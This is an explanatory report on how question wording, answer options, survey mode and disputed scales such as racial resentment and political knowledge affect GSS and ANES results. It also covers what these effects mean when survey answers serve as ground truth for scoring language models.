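Two surveys of the same people could still produce different results, because responses depend on how a question is asked. The name given to a policy, the answer options and the presence of an interviewer all affect the percentages, sometimes by more than the sampling errors described so far.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The best-known case comes from the GSS, which since 1973 has listed national problems and asked whether the country spends too much money, too little, or about the right amount on each. One of the 11 original entries is "welfare." In 1984 NORC ran a split-ballot experiment with three versions of the list, each given to a random third of the sample. The second version replaced "welfare" with "assistance to the poor," and the third replaced it with "caring for the poor." NORC dropped the third version after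 that year and kept giving the other two to random halves of the sample.

Tom W. Smith of NORC analyzed the first two rounds in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*. In 1984, 24.6 percent said the country spent too little on welfare, compared with 64.0 percent for assistance to the poor and 69.3 percent for caring for the poor. In 1985, the figures were 19.3 percent for welfare and 64.7 percent for assistance. In *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, Smith (2006) found that the gap between welfare and assistance averaged 43.7 points over 15 surveys and never fell below 38. In the 2010 GSS, about two-thirds wanted more spent on assistance to the poor and one-quarter wanted more spent on welfare, according to the Shanker Institute's *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?*. Two in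 five said the country spent too much on welfare, compared with one in ten for assistance.

The GSS file stores the two versions in separate columns, whose names differ by a final Y. If a tester prompts a model with one wording and scores it against the column for the other, the mismatch will produce an error of about 44 points even if the model is accurate.

Smith tested two explanations for the gap, one of which was that "welfare" is a code word for race. If so, racial attitudes should predict answers about welfare better than answers about the poor. Smith measured how strongly each set of answers was associated with 20 GSS questions on race, using gamma, which runs from −1 to 1. The average gamma was 0.228 for welfare and 0.237 for assistance to the poor in 1984, and 0.254 and 0.246 in 1985. Smith concluded that racial connotations do not explain the gap. That may be too strong, since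 a word could make people with all racial attitudes less generous by the same amount and leave the correlations unchanged. Martin Gilens later used other evidence in *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999) to argue that racial stereotypes are central to opposition to welfare.

Smith preferred the other explanation, that "welfare" makes people think of waste. In 1984, people who thought their taxes were too high tended to oppose spending on welfare but not spending on the poor. This evidence is indirect because the GSS had no questions about government waste. The link between views on taxes and welfare spending also disappeared in 1985, which Smith treated as an outlier.

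The two versions may also be about different things. The Shanker Institute notes that many people take "welfare" to mean one cash program, which is a tiny part of what the government spends on the poor. Someone could consistently want less of that program and more help overall.

### YouGov's experiment

YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024) tested the same words in June 2024 and found a different result. YouGov randomly assigned 1,110 adult citizens from its opt-in panel to answer questions about either government "welfare" or government "assistance." One question was whether various groups received too much, the right amount or not enough. For "people who are poor," 55 percent of the welfare half and 56 percent of the assistance half said not enough. YouGov found no significant difference between the words and combined the two halves.

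With about 555 people in each half and unequal weights, only a difference of around 7 points or more would have been statistically significant. YouGov could therefore have missed a small effect, but not one of 44 points.

The second GSS version replaces "welfare" with "assistance" and also mentions the poor, whereas YouGov changed only the first word and named the recipients in both versions. A GSS respondent who hears "welfare" therefore has to imagine who receives it. Who receives the money clearly matters, since the share answering "not enough" ranged from 22 percent for immigrants to 67 percent for veterans.

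Much of the GSS gap most likely comes from naming the poor. But YouGov also asked about the amount provided rather than about spending, offered "not sure" as an answer, and ran its experiment 14 years after the 2010 GSS, when the word "welfare" may have provoked less negative reactions. A test could separate these causes by asking four random groups the same question with "welfare," "welfare for the poor," "assistance" or "assistance to the poor."

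Other wordings produce different results. In an AP-NORC poll (2025), 54 percent said the government spends too little on "assistance for those in need," and 22 percent said too much. A researcher checking whether a model reflects public support for helping the poor could therefore choose a benchmark of 25, 54, 56 or 67 percent, though the year and sample also differ.

### Most wordings matter less

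The welfare item is an extreme case. Smith compared the standard and alternative wordings of all 11 entries, using answers from about 29,300 respondents from 1984 to 2004. The table shows the difference between the two wordings in the share of respondents saying "too little."

| Standard wording | Alternative | Standard minus alternative, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
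| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of Blacks | Assistance to Blacks | +7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| Improving the nation's education system | Education | −4.0 |
| Improving and protecting the environment | The environment | −1.3 |
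| The military, armaments and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

The differences for health and foreign aid, which the table omits, were also about a point or less. Entries that describe solving a problem mostly draw more support than entries that name a program, but the reverse is true for education. It would be hard to predict from the wording alone which items are sensitive to such changes, and most survey items have never been tested this way.

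### Two-sided introductions and numbered scales

Many GSS and ANES questions begin by describing two opposing views. For the GSS item *helppoor*, the interviewer says that some people think the government in Washington should do everything possible to raise the living standards of poor Americans, and places them at point 1 on a card. Others, at point 5, think each person should take care of himself. The interviewer then asks where the respondent stands, or whether they haven't made up their mind. The ANES has a similar seven-point question about jobs and living standards, at the end of which the interviewer asks whether the respondent hasn't thought much about it.

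An introduction like this presents both views as respectable and spells out the alternative to each, but the question writer still has to choose the two positions. "Everything possible" is a demanding standard, so someone who favors a good deal of government help may choose a middle answer.

Of the 1,563 people asked this item in 2018, 44 percent chose point 3, before weighting. The data file labels that point "agree with both," but people may also have chosen it because they held a moderate view or had no view. Points 2 and 4 have no description, so two people with the same opinion can pick different numbers. The average answer was 2.84, but averaging assumes that the steps between points are equal, which the question does not ensure. A model could also reach 2.84 by giving almost everyone a 3, which would miss the roughly one quarter of respondents who chose the two ends of the scale.

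### Agree/disagree and support/oppose

Other items present only one view. The GSS asks people whether they agree or disagree that "Most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women." Such statements are quick to answer and easy to combine into scales, but respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a bias called acquiescence. In a 1970s experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, nearly 60 percent of one random group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. A similar share of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. A survey using only one of these statements would have seemed to show a majority for that side.

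The CES often asks people to support or oppose a short proposal, such as "Ban assault rifles." It offers no middle position and no "don't know," although respondents can skip a question. This format suits a study of Congress, because members have to vote yes or no on a bill and the CES compares their votes with the views of the people they represent. It is less suited to describing public opinion, because "support" can come from someone who has never considered the proposal or someone who has campaigned for it, and the answers are counted the same way.

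### Offering or hiding a third answer

A GSS experiment shows how much difference a missing answer can make. In a face-to-face interview, the interviewer reads out two answers but can record a third, such as "it depends," if the respondent volunteers it. A web page has to either show the third answer or leave it out. In 2021 and 2022 NORC showed it to a random half of web respondents, and Sparkman, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys*, compared the halves. These are some of the 2022 results, in percent:

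| Question and answer | Third answer hidden | Third answer shown | Shown, counting only people who took a side | Share choosing the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts are not harsh enough with criminals | 71.3 | 49.7 | 84 | 40.5 ("about right") |
| Divorce should be easier | 68.0 | 33.1 | 73 | 54.4 ("stay as is") |
| Most people can be trusted | 31.6 | 16.6 | 27 | 39.3 ("it depends") |
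| Marijuana should be legal | 75.4 | 62.9 | 74 | 15.1 ("no opinion") |

When respondents are not shown the third answer, a large majority appears to want harsher courts and easier divorce. When they are shown it, neither position has a majority, and more than half would keep divorce law as it is. The difference was significant for nearly all of the 19 questions in the experiment.

Dropping the third answer and rescaling the rest to 100 percent, much as testers rescale a model's probabilities over the option letters, fixes this for marijuana but not for the courts. It gives 74 percent for marijuana, close to 75.4, but 84 percent for the courts instead of 71.3. The rescaled courts figure covers only people with a definite complaint, who overwhelmingly wanted harsher courts. Comparing the two halves suggests that people who would have said "about right" split almost evenly when they had to choose.

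Neither web version of the trust question reproduces what interviewers used to record. In 2018, 4.6 percent of respondents volunteered "it depends". In 2021 and 2022 combined, 37.6 percent of web respondents gave that answer when it was shown and 0.2 percent when it was hidden. Sparkman and colleagues therefore advise "extreme caution" in combining the versions.

Hiding the third answer can also distort comparisons between groups. People with graduate degrees had 3.7 times the odds of choosing "it depends" on the trust question as people who had not finished high school, and 2.3 times the odds of calling the courts "about right." But no group favored the third answer consistently, so a single correction for education would not work across questions.

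### Grids, web pages and interviewers

Layout mattered much less. NORC's grid experiment in the same years covered the abortion and suicide questions, with up to four on a page. In 2021, 60.1 percent of the grid group and 54.7 percent of the other group supported legal abortion if the woman wants it for any reason. In 2022, the groups differed by about 6 points on abortion after rape. These were the only two significant differences in 18 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Sparkman and colleagues consider it reasonable to combine the formats, but note that these grids were short and had only yes/no answers, so the result may not hold for the long rating grids common in other web surveys.

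NORC also tested the order of modes by randomly assigning each household in the 2022 sample to start with either the web or an interviewer, then following up with nonrespondents in the other mode. In the web-first group, the follow-up covered only about a fifth of nonrespondents. Wells, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs*, compared the groups on 177 attitude questions with 614 answer categories. Among people who responded in the first mode, 30 percent of the answer shares differed significantly between the groups, some by more than 10 points. After the follow-up, fewer than 4 percent did, no more than chance would produce, and 83 percent of the differences were within 3 points. Response rates were almost identical, at 50.8 percent for web-first and 49.9 percent for interviewer-first. Starting with the web cut costs by over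 30 percent.

The experiment supports starting with the web, but it doesn't show that people answer alike on the web and in person. The first comparison mixes the effect of mode with differences in who responded, since web respondents were more often white, married and college-educated. The second compares two samples that each contain both modes. About 60 percent of the web-first group and 28 percent of the interviewer-first group answered on the web. If answering on the web moved an item by 10 points, the groups would differ by only about 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 points, which is easy to miss in samples of this size. NORC says that it did not design the experiment to compare modes directly and encourages users to check whether their results depend on mode. Experiments that assign modes at random usually find small effects, with larger ones on sensitive subjects and where an interviewer is present.

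### Why the GSS keeps old wording

Like the ANES, the GSS keeps old wording so that its trends stay comparable. The reasoning is simple arithmetic:

measured change = real change + (wording effect now − wording effect then)

If a wording always lowers support by 20 points, the survey will understate support but measure changes in it correctly. Smith's data mostly support the assumption that wording effects are constant. For eight of the 11 spending items, the effect showed no significant change over 20 years. A question about "welfare" may therefore be a good measure of whether Americans have become more generous, even if it is a poor measure of how generous they are.

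Keeping old wording can also cause problems, because the same words may not measure the same thing over time. The GSS kept asking about "halting the rising crime rate" through the 1990s, when crime was falling. In 1990 that wording drew 14 points more support for spending than "law enforcement" did, but by 2004 the difference was 4.6 points. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed that the premise was false, though "law enforcement" may also have become more appealing. Some old items also use "himself" for everyone, and NORC tested gender-neutral wording in the 2021 and 2022 surveys.

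A bigger break came with the pandemic, when the GSS, which had relied mainly on face-to-face interviews until 2018, moved mostly to the web in 2021. It has mixed the two since. In *What's New in 2024*, NORC asks users to state in their publications that changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024 relative to earlier trends may reflect real change, the new methods, or both.

Answers to the marijuana question vary widely with the survey mode and whether "no opinion" is shown. In 2018, 59.0 percent of respondents wanted marijuana to be legal. In the later surveys the figure was 61.7 percent on the web with "no opinion" shown, 67.8 percent with an interviewer (2022 only) and 74.6 percent on the web with "no opinion" hidden. The rise since 2018 is about 3, 9 or 16 points, depending on which figure is used. Some of the difference between the web and interview figures comes from who answered in each mode, but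 the two web figures come from random halves, so who answered should not explain the gap between them.

*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares answers to 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024 with the 2016–2018 results, after weighting web and interview respondents to the same demographic totals. Interview answers were closer to the earlier results on 70 percent of the questions, and web answers were closer on 30 percent. This suggests that the change of mode accounts for part of the apparent shift in opinion. It doesn't show that interviews are more accurate, because people may have been hiding the same views from interviewers in both periods. Weighting also can't remove differences between the two groups that the demographic totals don't capture. The 2022 and 2024 results are therefore an uncertain ground truth for testing whether a model has kept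 up with opinion since 2018.

### What a survey answer is

Whether a survey question has a right version depends on what people are doing when they answer it. Political scientists have three main accounts of this, all of which draw on ANES interviews.

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart were correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been weaker over four years. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions on this question and the rest answered more or less at random. He called such answers "non-attitudes."

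Christopher Achen reanalyzed these interviews in 1975 and blamed the questions. In his account people have stable attitudes, but vague items measure them with a lot of random error. Suppose that the answers from any two of the three interviews correlate at 0.4. If the amount of error stays the same, the reliability of the item, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real attitudes, is:

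reliability = r(1956, 1958) × r(1958, 1960) ÷ r(1956, 1960) = 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4

The correlation between the underlying attitudes is the observed correlation divided by the reliability, or 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1, which would mean that attitudes are perfectly stable. But the same three correlations also arise under Converse's account, in which 40 percent of people never change their answer and 60 percent flip a coin each time, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which account is right.

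The accounts imply different problems with treating a survey as the truth. If Converse is right, a true distribution of opinion exists only for people who have opinions. Suppose 40 percent of the public have real views on gun permits and favor them by 80 to 20, while everyone else guesses and splits evenly. The survey will show 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62 percent in favor, and a model that also gives 62 percent has matched a mixture of opinions and guesses. If Achen is right, everyone belongs in the true distribution, but the survey measures it with error. With a reliability of 0.4, 60 percent of the variance on a numbered scale is error, so a model that matched the spread of human answers perfectly would overstate how much attitudes vary.

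John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a third account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people have no ready-made answer to most questions. People carry many considerations, often conflicting ones, and answer from whichever come to mind at the time. Part of the evidence came from a 1987 ANES pilot study, in which interviewers asked people what they had been thinking about as they answered, and many mentioned reasons on both sides. Someone who worries about both poverty and waste might say "too little" after hearing about the poor and "too much" after hearing about welfare, and mean both answers. On this view, the public has a range of possible answers on such a subject, and each wording, set of options and mode draws out some of them, so there is no single distribution of opinion for a survey to uncover.

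The welfare experiment fits Zaller and Feldman's account best. Random error alone cannot explain it, because errors of the kind Achen described would largely cancel out within each half of the sample. Pure guessing would also affect both halves equally. A defender of Achen could reply that the items measure two real attitudes, one toward a program and one toward poor people. This is hard to rule out. If so, there are two true distributions, and the tester has to decide which one the model should match.

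Zaller and Feldman's theory also predicts that wording will barely change the answers if nearly everyone's considerations point the same way, or if different wordings bring the same considerations to mind. Over 20 years of the GSS, wording hardly affected support for spending on defense and space exploration, so a model's gap from those figures is much less likely to be due to wording than its gap from the welfare figure.

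## Scales whose meaning is disputed

Survey researchers often combine several items into one score, called a scale, because a single answer contains a lot of random error, and these errors partly cancel when the items measure the same attitude. They then name the score, for example "egalitarianism" or "political knowledge." The name is a claim about why people answered as they did, and it can be wrong even if every answer is recorded correctly. People who score a language model on a scale usually adopt its name too.

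### Four answers and a name

The ANES racial resentment scale is one of the most disputed. Its four items have appeared in every major ANES study since 1986, according to Kam (2019). Each is a statement about Black Americans, and respondents choose one of five answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly."

| Item | Statement, paraphrased | Answer that adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Favors | Irish, Italian, Jewish and other minorities overcame prejudice and worked their way up, and Black people should do so too, without special favors | Agree strongly |
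| Try hard | Black people would be as well off as white people if they tried harder | Agree strongly |
| Deserve | In recent years Black people have gotten less than they deserve | Disagree strongly |
| Conditions | Slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black people to work their way out of the lower class | Disagree strongly |

*A Matter of Principle* (Enders, 2019) gives 2 points for a neutral answer and none for the answer at the opposite end, so the total runs from 0 to 16. The averages for white respondents in Roos et al. (2019) convert to about 10.5 in 2012 and 9.3 in 2016 on this scoring.

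Different sets of answers can produce the same total. A person who strongly agrees with all four statements scores 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8, and so does a person who is neutral on all of them.

Researchers usually defend a scale by showing that its items go together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* is roughly:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

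Enders notes that alpha for the racial resentment scale typically exceeds 0.70, which most researchers consider acceptable. Alpha depends on the number of items and how strongly they correlate, so four items with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 1.6 ÷ 2.2 = 0.73. It would be just as high if all four items measured views on government help, or a mixture of those views and prejudice. Adding items doesn't settle what the scale measures either. The appendix to *Disfavor or Favor*, a study of white Americans' racial attitudes, reports that a six-item version correlates with the four-item one at 0.98.

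Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders named the scale in their book *Divided by Color* (1996). They wanted to explain why most white Americans had stopped endorsing segregation and claims of biological inferiority but still opposed many policies meant to reduce racial inequality. They argued that the old prejudice had been replaced by a new one, which combined anger at Black people with the belief that Black people violate American values of hard work and self-reliance. They considered this new prejudice the most important influence on white opinion about racial policy. Calling the total "racial resentment" assumes much of this theory, including that a person who agrees with the "try hard" statement is expressing hostility.

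### Is it prejudice or a view on policy?

In 2000 the sociologist Howard Schuman objected that the items come very close to asking about policy. Someone who thinks Black people should get no "special favors" will probably oppose preferential hiring, but if both opinions express the same view, saying that the first causes the second explains little.

Carmines, Sniderman and Easter (2011), in *On the Meaning, Measurement, and Implications of Racial Resentment*, tested this objection with ANES data from 1992, 2000 and 2004. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed set of underlying attitudes reproduces the correlations among answers. The analysis covered the resentment items, questions on racial policy (such as preferential hiring) and questions on stereotypes (such as whether Black people are lazier than white people). They reasoned that if resentment is prejudice,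 its items should group with the stereotype questions. A model grouping them with the policy questions fit better, so they concluded that the scale measures views on racial policy.

Roos et al. replied by repeating the analysis and adding a model in which resentment, stereotypes and policy views are three separate attitudes. They compared the models using a version of the Bayesian information criterion:

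criterion = χ² − degrees of freedom × ln(number of respondents)

Here χ² measures how badly the model misses the observed correlations. The rest of the formula penalizes complicated models, and lower values are better.

| ANES year | Resentment grouped with stereotypes | Resentment grouped with policy views | Grouped with policy views, with added links between items | All three separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
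| 1992 | 1,046 | 346 | 108 | −43 |
| 2000 | 203 | −12 | −46 | −124 |
| 2004 | 216 | −17 | −53 | −62 |

The model with three separate attitudes fits best in every year. Part of its advantage comes from allowing some items to be linked for reasons other than the shared attitude. When Roos et al. gave the Carmines model the same links, its fit came much closer, especially in 2004. The three-attitude model also fit better than the other models in later ANES data, in an online sample and among University of Alabama students, though it fit the students' answers poorly.

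The reply shows that resentment and policy views are statistically distinguishable but closely related, with an estimated correlation between 0.82 and 0.96, or 67 to 92 percent shared variance. Roos et al. interpret this to mean that resentment strongly predicts policy views, while Schuman would call them two aspects of one attitude. Factor analysis can't be used to determine which reading is right because it relies only on correlations, which don't establish causation.

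The name that Carmines and colleagues prefer, "racial policy attitudes," is also questionable, because the policy questions may not measure a single attitude. In the data that Roos et al. pooled, one underlying attitude explained only 20 to 57 percent of the variation in each policy item, and the overall fit was poor.

### Is it prejudice or conservatism?

Other critics say the scale measures conservatism. A person who opposes special government help for anyone, and who thinks people get ahead by working hard, could choose the "resentful" answers without disliking Black people. Paul Sniderman, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, had made this argument since the 1980s.

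In a 2017 working paper, Riley Carney and Ryan Enos tested the racial resentment scale by replacing Black people in its statements with other groups. If the scale measures hostility specific to Black people, conservatives should give less resentful answers about the other groups. They found only small differences among conservatives. Liberals' answers varied much more, because they were more sympathetic to Black people than to the other groups. This suggests that a high score reflects a general view of disadvantaged groups, while a low score reflects a view about Black people in particular. The experiment doesn't rule out prejudice, because someone could be hostile to several groups, or could give the same answer about each group for different reasons.

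In *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race Conscious Programs*, Feldman and Huddy (2005) asked 760 white residents of New York State about a college scholarship program and randomly varied the race of the students it would help. Among liberals, racial resentment scores predicted opposition to helping Black students in particular. Among conservatives, high scores went with opposition to the program regardless of the students' race. The same score may mean different things for liberals and conservatives.

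Defenders of the scale also cite experimental evidence. Enders cites a 2013 study by Christopher DeSante in which people divided money between welfare applicants and reducing a state budget deficit. White participants who scored high on the scale were more inclined than others to put money toward the deficit instead of giving it to a Black applicant. In a 2017 study by Kevin Wallsten and colleagues, scores on the scale predicted white opposition to paying college athletes, an issue that has little to do with the size of government.

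Simmons and Bobo (2019), in *Understanding "No Special Favors"*, classified the reasons that respondents gave for their answers to the scale. The reasons were mostly about race and seldom about non-racial politics, which counts against the view that the scale measures conservatism. But respondents expressed hostility toward Black people much less often than concern about the relative position of racial groups. They also talked about individualism, fairness and the causes of racial inequality.

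People don't always know or admit why they hold an opinion, and someone hiding a dislike of Black people would probably talk about fairness. Taken at face value, though, these explanations support the word "racial" in the scale's name better than the word "resentment." They are also compatible with Carney and Enos's results, because respondents can be thinking about race when they answer a question about Black people and still give much the same answer about another group.

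### Measurement invariance

Feldman and Huddy's result raises the question of whether a scale works the same way in every group. The formal condition is measurement invariance:

P(answer | attitude, group) = P(answer | attitude)

People with the same attitude should be equally likely to get any given score, whatever their group, though groups can still differ in their average attitude. If this condition fails, groups with identical attitudes can get different scores.

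Suppose that half of group A and half of group B have a low level of some attitude, and the other half of each have a high level. The scale has two statements and gives a point for each agreement. The table shows the percentage who agree:

| | Low level | High level | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1, both groups | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Statement 2, group A | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Statement 2, group B | 50 | 90 | 70 |

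Group A's average score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and group B's is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. A researcher would conclude that group B has more of the attitude, although both groups have the same amount. This could happen if statement 2 mentions "special favors" and people in group B dislike special favors for anyone. This kind of error could also hide a real difference.

Enders looked for such failures in the racial resentment scale by comparing white liberals and conservatives in the 1992, 2004 and 2016 ANES. The method tests for differential item functioning, which is a failure of invariance in a single item. In simplified form, it fits this equation to each item:

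answer = a + b × resentment + c × conservative + d × (resentment × conservative)

Resentment is a score estimated from all four items, and "conservative" is 1 for conservatives and 0 for liberals. If *c* is not zero, conservatives give higher or lower answers than liberals with the same resentment score. If *d* is not zero, the item is more closely tied to resentment in one group than in the other. Enders ran the tests with three definitions of a conservative: people who call themselves conservative, people who want less government spending, and people who believe in limited government.

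In 1992 and 2004 combined, only 2 of 48 tests were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance. In 2016, 10 of 24 were significant. Self-described conservatives accounted for half of those 10 significant results. The "try hard" item, which critics often single out, was among the least affected.

Enders then corrected the 2016 scale by letting the affected items work differently in each group. The corrected scores correlated with the originals at 0.98 or higher, and both sets predicted opinions on aid to minorities, preferential hiring and health insurance about equally well.

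This is good evidence that no single item badly distorts the scale, but the test can't detect a distortion that all four items share. If conservatism added one point to every answer, a conservative's total would be four points higher, and each answer would look normal for someone with that total. Enders acknowledges that the correction needs at least one item that works properly.

In the same study, resentment in 1992 had a correlation of only 0.13 with views on government spending and almost none with belief in limited government. If conservative principles had been raising all four answers, both correlations should have been larger. Both had grown by 2016, so the evidence against the conservatism reading is weaker for recent data, which testers are most likely to use.

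### Political knowledge

Failures of invariance also affect scales with right and wrong answers. The ANES has long asked people to name the jobs of public figures and to say which party or candidate is more liberal on various issues. Researchers use the number of correct answers as a measure of political knowledge.

Pietryka and MacIntosh (2013), in *An Analysis of ANES Items and Their Use*, tested scales of 14 or 15 such items from 1992, 1996, 2000 and 2004. They compared groups defined by gender, age, education, income, use of news media and political participation. The scales failed for almost every grouping. The main exception was the grouping by whether people got campaign news from television, for which the scales passed in all four years.

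Open-ended questions about public figures were among the worst items. To get credit for William Rehnquist, for example, a respondent had to say that he was Chief Justice. A person who says "don't know" gets the same zero as one who guesses wrong, and earlier research found that women guess less often than men. Some of the apparent gender gap in knowledge may therefore reflect willingness to guess. The gap also shrinks or disappears when the questions cover topics such as social services.

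Pietryka and MacIntosh also built a six-item scale for each year that passed the test for most groupings, including gender. The table shows the gap between men and women on both versions, in standard deviations:

| ANES year | Full scale | Six items |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 1996 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 2000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 2004 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The full scale makes the gender gap look too large in 1992 and 2000 and too small in 1996 and 2004. After accounting for other traits, Pietryka and MacIntosh estimate that about a third of the gap in 1992 and 2000 came from the faulty scale. The large discrepancy in 2004 is less certain, because the same analysis found no significant distortion of the gap that year. They conclude that researchers can't predict the direction of the error, so they can't simply adjust for it.

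The six-item scales are an imperfect standard. Pietryka and MacIntosh chose the items partly because they passed, and a short scale has fewer chances to fail. The analysis also left out Black respondents, so it can't show whether either version allows fair comparisons between Black and white Americans.

*ANES Scales Often Don't Measure What You Think They Measure* (Pietryka and MacIntosh, 2022) examined 13 commonly used attitude scales in the 2012 and 2016 ANES, comparing groups such as women and men, rich and poor, and Republicans and Democrats. The abstract, posted on UC Davis' *UCD Political Science Alum Matt Pietryka's has a forthcoming article*, reports widespread failures of invariance, meaning that the scales did not measure the same thing in the same way across groups. These failures often changed the estimated size of a difference between groups, and sometimes its direction. The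 abstract says researchers need to reconsider the causes and consequences of authoritarianism and egalitarianism in particular.

### Does failing the test rule out comparison?

Some researchers think such results are less damaging than they sound. A failed test shows that the groups differ in how they answer, but in a large sample even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. How much the distortion matters depends on its size relative to the gap a researcher wants to measure. If conservatives score six points higher than liberals on the 16-point resentment scale and a faulty item accounts for half a point of that, the remaining gap is still large. In the 1992 knowledge data, the gap between people with and without college degrees was 1.16 standard deviations on the full scale and 1.10 on the six items, a difference that would change few conclusions.

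Christian Welzel and colleagues argued in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* (2021) that a scale used to compare countries can fail the usual invariance tests and still be useful if its national averages are related to other things, such as democracy, in the way theory predicts. This defense is weaker for the racial resentment scale, because the competing theories of what it measures make many of the same predictions. For example, people with high scores would oppose preferential hiring whether the scale measures prejudice, conservatism or views on racial policy.

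Another defense is to treat the total score as an index defined by its items, as a price index is defined by a basket of goods. Correctly naming the Chief Justice would then be part of what "knowledge" means, and there would be no hidden trait to measure unfairly. Pietryka and MacIntosh tested the related idea that the answers produce knowledge rather than reflect it, and found no support for it in the three years they could test. A researcher can still choose to define an index this way, but then has to give up the usual claim that it measures an attitude or ability beyond its items.

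A scale that fails the test can therefore still support some comparisons. A large gap between groups will often remain after a correction, though a small one may not. In the 2004 knowledge data, the gap between older and younger people was 0.06 standard deviations on the full scale and 0.18 on the six items.

### What a model's score on such a scale means

Even if a language model reproduces every answer to a scale, a report can misdescribe what the model has reproduced. Suppose a tester creates a synthetic respondent for each white participant in the 2016 ANES, and the model gives exactly the answers that the participants gave. The synthetic respondents would then have the same average racial resentment score as the participants, about 9.3. One report could say that the model reproduces white Americans' prejudice, and another that it reproduces their views on racial policy. The match wouldn't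 show which report is right, because Kinder and Sanders disagree with their critics about what the answers mean.

Testers who score a model without a persona also need to know what counts as neutral. A model that rejects the "favors" and "try hard" statements as strongly as possible, and accepts the other two just as strongly, scores 0. The appendix to *Disfavor or Favor* reviews 19 papers that used the scale in leading political science journals from 2010 onward. Fifteen treated it only as a measure of negative attitudes toward Black people, so that 0 means no prejudice. On another reading, low scores mean favoring Black people and the neutral point is somewhere in the middle, so a model that scores 0 isn't neutral.

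The scale doesn't show which score is neutral. The plan for *Disfavor or Favor* therefore had white respondents choose between fictional job applicants whose race was assigned at random. People count as neutral in this experiment if an applicant's race has no effect on their choices, and researchers can then check how those people score on the scale. Similar problems arise with ideology scores for language models.

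The scale's label is even more doubtful for models than for people. Kinder and Sanders's theory is about white Americans, and both Enders and Roos et al. tested the scale mainly on white respondents. Applying the label to models also assumes invariance, meaning that the scale measures the same thing in models as in people, and there is little reason to expect that. A model trained to avoid offensive statements may reject the "try hard" item because of how it sounds, regardless of how the model would choose between job applicants. Its low total would then be weak evidence of how it treats Black people.

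## How survey answers become a model's score

A tester makes a series of decisions to turn a survey's data file into a model's score, and most of them carry over an assumption from the survey or add a new one. The GSS spending item, which has "assistance to the poor" and "welfare" versions, can illustrate this.

### Choosing the item and the answers to keep

The tester first decides which items to use. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used 100 of these, drawn from a set of 500 on which demographic groups often disagree. Divisive questions are useful for checking whether a model can tell groups apart, but a score on them doesn't estimate how well the model matches opinion in general.

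Some testers also reword the survey questions. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, left out questions about income, health and personal experience from the World Values Survey, and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life" so that models would refuse less often. The human answers still came from people who heard the original wording. Comparing the models' answers with theirs assumes that the change doesn't matter, which is risky given the results of the welfare experiment.

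Taking an item out of its questionnaire can matter too. In the GSS, "assistance to the poor" comes eleventh in a list that starts with space exploration and the environment. Respondents can weigh it against the ten problems they have just heard about, while a model usually gets the question alone.

The tester then has to decide how to treat people who gave no usable answer. GSS interviewers can record "don't know" but don't offer it as an option. Santurkar and colleagues drop refusals from both the human and the model answers, rescale the rest to 100 percent, and compare refusal rates separately. Dropping people assumes they would have split like everyone else. If 8 percent say "don't know" and 65 percent of the others say "too little," the share of all respondents who lean that way could be anywhere from 60 to 68 percent.

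### Applying the weights

The human answer distribution is a weighted count:

share of option *i* = sum of the weights of people who chose *i* ÷ sum of all weights

Giving everyone a weight of 1 assumes that the respondents already resemble the population. Suppose that graduates are 45 percent of respondents but 36 percent of adults, and that 75 percent of graduates and 60 percent of non-graduates say "too little." The unweighted result is 66.8 percent and the weighted result is 65.4 percent. The difference is small, but it would be larger for items where graduates and non-graduates disagree more.

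A tester who uses weights has to choose among several. According to the documentation of *gss_2024*, a ready-made extract of the survey, one GSS weight adjusts the sample to population totals and another also corrects for differences in who responds. NORC supplies a third for analyses that include the added AmeriSpeak panel members and a fourth for a follow-on survey that 1,065 people completed.

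NORC advises against analyzing GSS answers from one survey mode alone, such as the web, because it designed the sample to be used as a whole. A tester might otherwise want to keep only the people who answered on the web, since models answer in text.

### Building a persona from the recorded traits

For a persona prompt, the tester turns columns of the data file into a description. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways: giving the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, presenting it as a short autobiographical reply, and telling the model to pretend to be, for example, a Democrat. All three treat people with the same listed traits as interchangeable.

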